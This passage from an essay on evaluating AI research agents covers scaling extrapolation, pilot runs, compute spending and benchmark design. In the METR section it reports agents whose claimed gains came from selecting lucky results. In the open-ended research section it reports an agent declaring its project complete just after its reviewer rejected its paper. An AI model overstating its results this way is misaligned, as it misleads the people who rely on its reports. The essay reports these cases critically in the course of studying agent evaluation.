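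Letting an agent change scale can do harm if the agent keeps its old settings without retesting them. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study from August, describes an agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then moved to one with 22 million. Blending pairs of training images had made the small model worse by 0.68 percentage points, but it made the larger one better by 0.77. The agent carried over its old settings and retested them only after a person prompted it. The new task also had 100 types of image instead of 10, so model size may not have caused the reversal, but the agent should have retested in either case. A simple safeguard is to record the model size and dataset behind every accepted change, and to retest the most important ones whenever the size or dataset changes.

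### Which shortcuts make a pilot misleading

An agent can write a new training program in minutes, but running it may take hours. Foster and colleagues therefore had an agent write 15 candidates at each step and run only the most promising one in full. They compared three ways of choosing that candidate on 20 tasks, with 24 hours on one chip for each task. A score of 1 matches the best published result.

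| How the agent chose | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model read the candidates and earlier results | 0.711 |
| The model also ran pilots of up to 5 minutes | 0.729 |
| Hypothetical: run all 15 at no extra cost and keep the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain, even though their running time counted towards the 24 hours. Both methods matched the random agent's final score after about 15 hours. However, each beat random choice in only about 59% of comparisons, and the confidence intervals barely excluded 50%. The evidence that choosing helps is therefore fairly weak, and the difference between reading and running pilots could be due to chance.

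A separate test used 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier searches, excluding the closest pairs. Single models that only read the candidates picked the better one 65 to 67% of the time. Accuracy was 78.5% with 5-minute pilots, 82.8% with 30-minute pilots and 84.0% with four-hour pilots, so running pilots 48 times as long added only 5.5 percentage points.

To fit a long program into a short pilot, the agent had to simplify it. Foster and colleagues searched the pilots' code for common shortcuts and compared accuracy with and without each:

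- Pilots on a sample of the training data were less reliable than pilots on all of it.
- Removing the learning-rate schedule or simplifying data augmentation (making altered copies of training examples) made the choice much worse.
- Most other shortcuts, such as training for fewer passes or training one model instead of several, went with better choices.
- Repeating the evaluation on different splits of the data did not help, often because the pilot ran out of time.

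A shortcut is dangerous if it removes what makes one candidate better. If two programs differ mainly in their learning-rate schedules, a pilot without schedules compares two nearly identical programs. The findings about shortcuts do not come from controlled experiments, though, because the agent chose its own shortcuts and may have chosen different ones for harder candidates.

### Training an agent to extrapolate

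The agents above had no special training in moving from small runs to large ones. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this skill in *AutoLLMResearch*. They collected results on model architecture, pretraining settings, RL settings and data mixtures for fine-tuning, which had taken more than a million chip-hours in total to produce. An agent proposes a configuration, and the software looks up the recorded result in seconds.

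The researchers trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the cheaper experiments and tested them on more expensive ones. The agent saw the best configurations from smaller runs and could try one to five configurations at the larger scale. Its score was the regret:

regret = (best result − result found) / (best result − worst result)

A regret of 0 means the agent found the best configuration, and 1 means it found only the worst. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an average regret of 0.247. Training it to imitate successful searches lowered this to 0.144, and adding RL lowered it to 0.035. GPT-5 and other general models without this training did worse, but they are now old.

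This is good evidence that an agent can learn something about scaling from past runs, but the jump in scale was modest. In the pretraining task, the test runs used about 3 to 13 times as much compute as the largest training example, while Beam's full run used about 15 times as much as its largest test. The agent could also make several attempts at the larger scale, and on the architecture task, regret was close to zero only from the second attempt on.

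Guo and colleagues also ran a deliberately unfair test, in which the RL settings that were best in every training example were the worst at the larger scale. The agent did much worse, and recovered once its training included less misleading examples. A developer's records could help an agent only if they included some recipes whose advantage had disappeared or reversed in larger models, and developers rarely have such records.

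### What an agent's improvements are worth

A fixed compute budget still leaves out the cost of the agent. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

METR ran such a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. From interviews and a language model's estimates, it put the cost of each 1% improvement at about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six agents up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, equivalent to a gain of about 1.3%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their programs, because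 these agents had only selected lucky results.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the agents' costs. Two leading human contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips to set 25 records between them, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. The agents' heavy use of chips may not reflect poor judgement, because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips and thinks its own set-up was inefficient.

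The dollar figures are very uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if a 1% improvement took only $1,000 of human work, and rise to $14,400 if it took $10,000. Newer models are also much better. On a related NanoGPT task, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the measured gap, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. The measure works best when progress is cheap to check, but METR notes that checking a pretraining improvement in a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute.

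Agents can also spend too little. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which the agents left over half of the money for their own model use unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected its paper again.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 1,000 chip-hours each to turn a 30-billion-parameter base model into a useful assistant. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after using 19, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. The test can't show whether stopping early was a good decision or a lucky one, because unused compute earned no credit and nobody continued the run to see what the agent had missed.

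### Designing a stronger test

A better test would score the choice of recipe and the cost of the evidence together. Using the earlier units, where 1 is 1% of the full run's cost, the score could be

score = gain from the chosen recipe − cost of the experiments

Suppose the best recipe gains 20 units and another gains 12. After subtracting what each agent spends on experiments, an agent that spends 15 units to find the best recipe scores 5, while one that spends 3 and settles for the other scores 9. Meng and colleagues avoided combining accuracy and cost because any exchange rate reflects one user's preferences. That is a good reason for a public benchmark to report them separately, but a developer can combine them because it knows roughly what its own compute and improvements are worth.

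The agent should also be able to design its own small experiments. A test designer could train one 1-billion-parameter model with each of 20 recipes, keep the results secret and let each agent run new experiments on 50-million-parameter models. With the same number of tokens per parameter, ten of these experiments would use 2.5% as much compute as one of the large runs.

A frontier developer could provide more realistic cases from its own sealed records. Before the test, it would fix the list of decisions, the evidence available at the time and the later results. It could also publish a hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. The agent would work inside the developer's systems to keep the recipes secret, and an outside evaluator would check the scoring. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four frontier companies relied on agents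 for budget decisions. The records should therefore still show what people chose, so the evaluator could compare the agent's choices directly with theirs.

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and researchers are right 70% of the time. A test would need about 290 independent decisions from the agent and as many from the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large runs are too scarce to provide that many, so most of the cases would have to come from the lower rungs of a scaling ladder.

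Registering predictions before a real run would test the agent directly at the largest scale. The agent and several researchers would each submit a choice of recipe and a forecast of the final loss and benchmark scores. This takes almost no extra compute and rules out leakage. But as with GPT-4's loss forecast, an accurate prediction would not show that the recipe was the best one. To check that, the developer could pick two rejected recipes at random and train them at the ladder's largest rung. For a ladder like Beam's, this would use about 13% as much compute as the full run. That is a lot of compute for testing an agent, but the developer would also learn how often its own process rejects good recipes.
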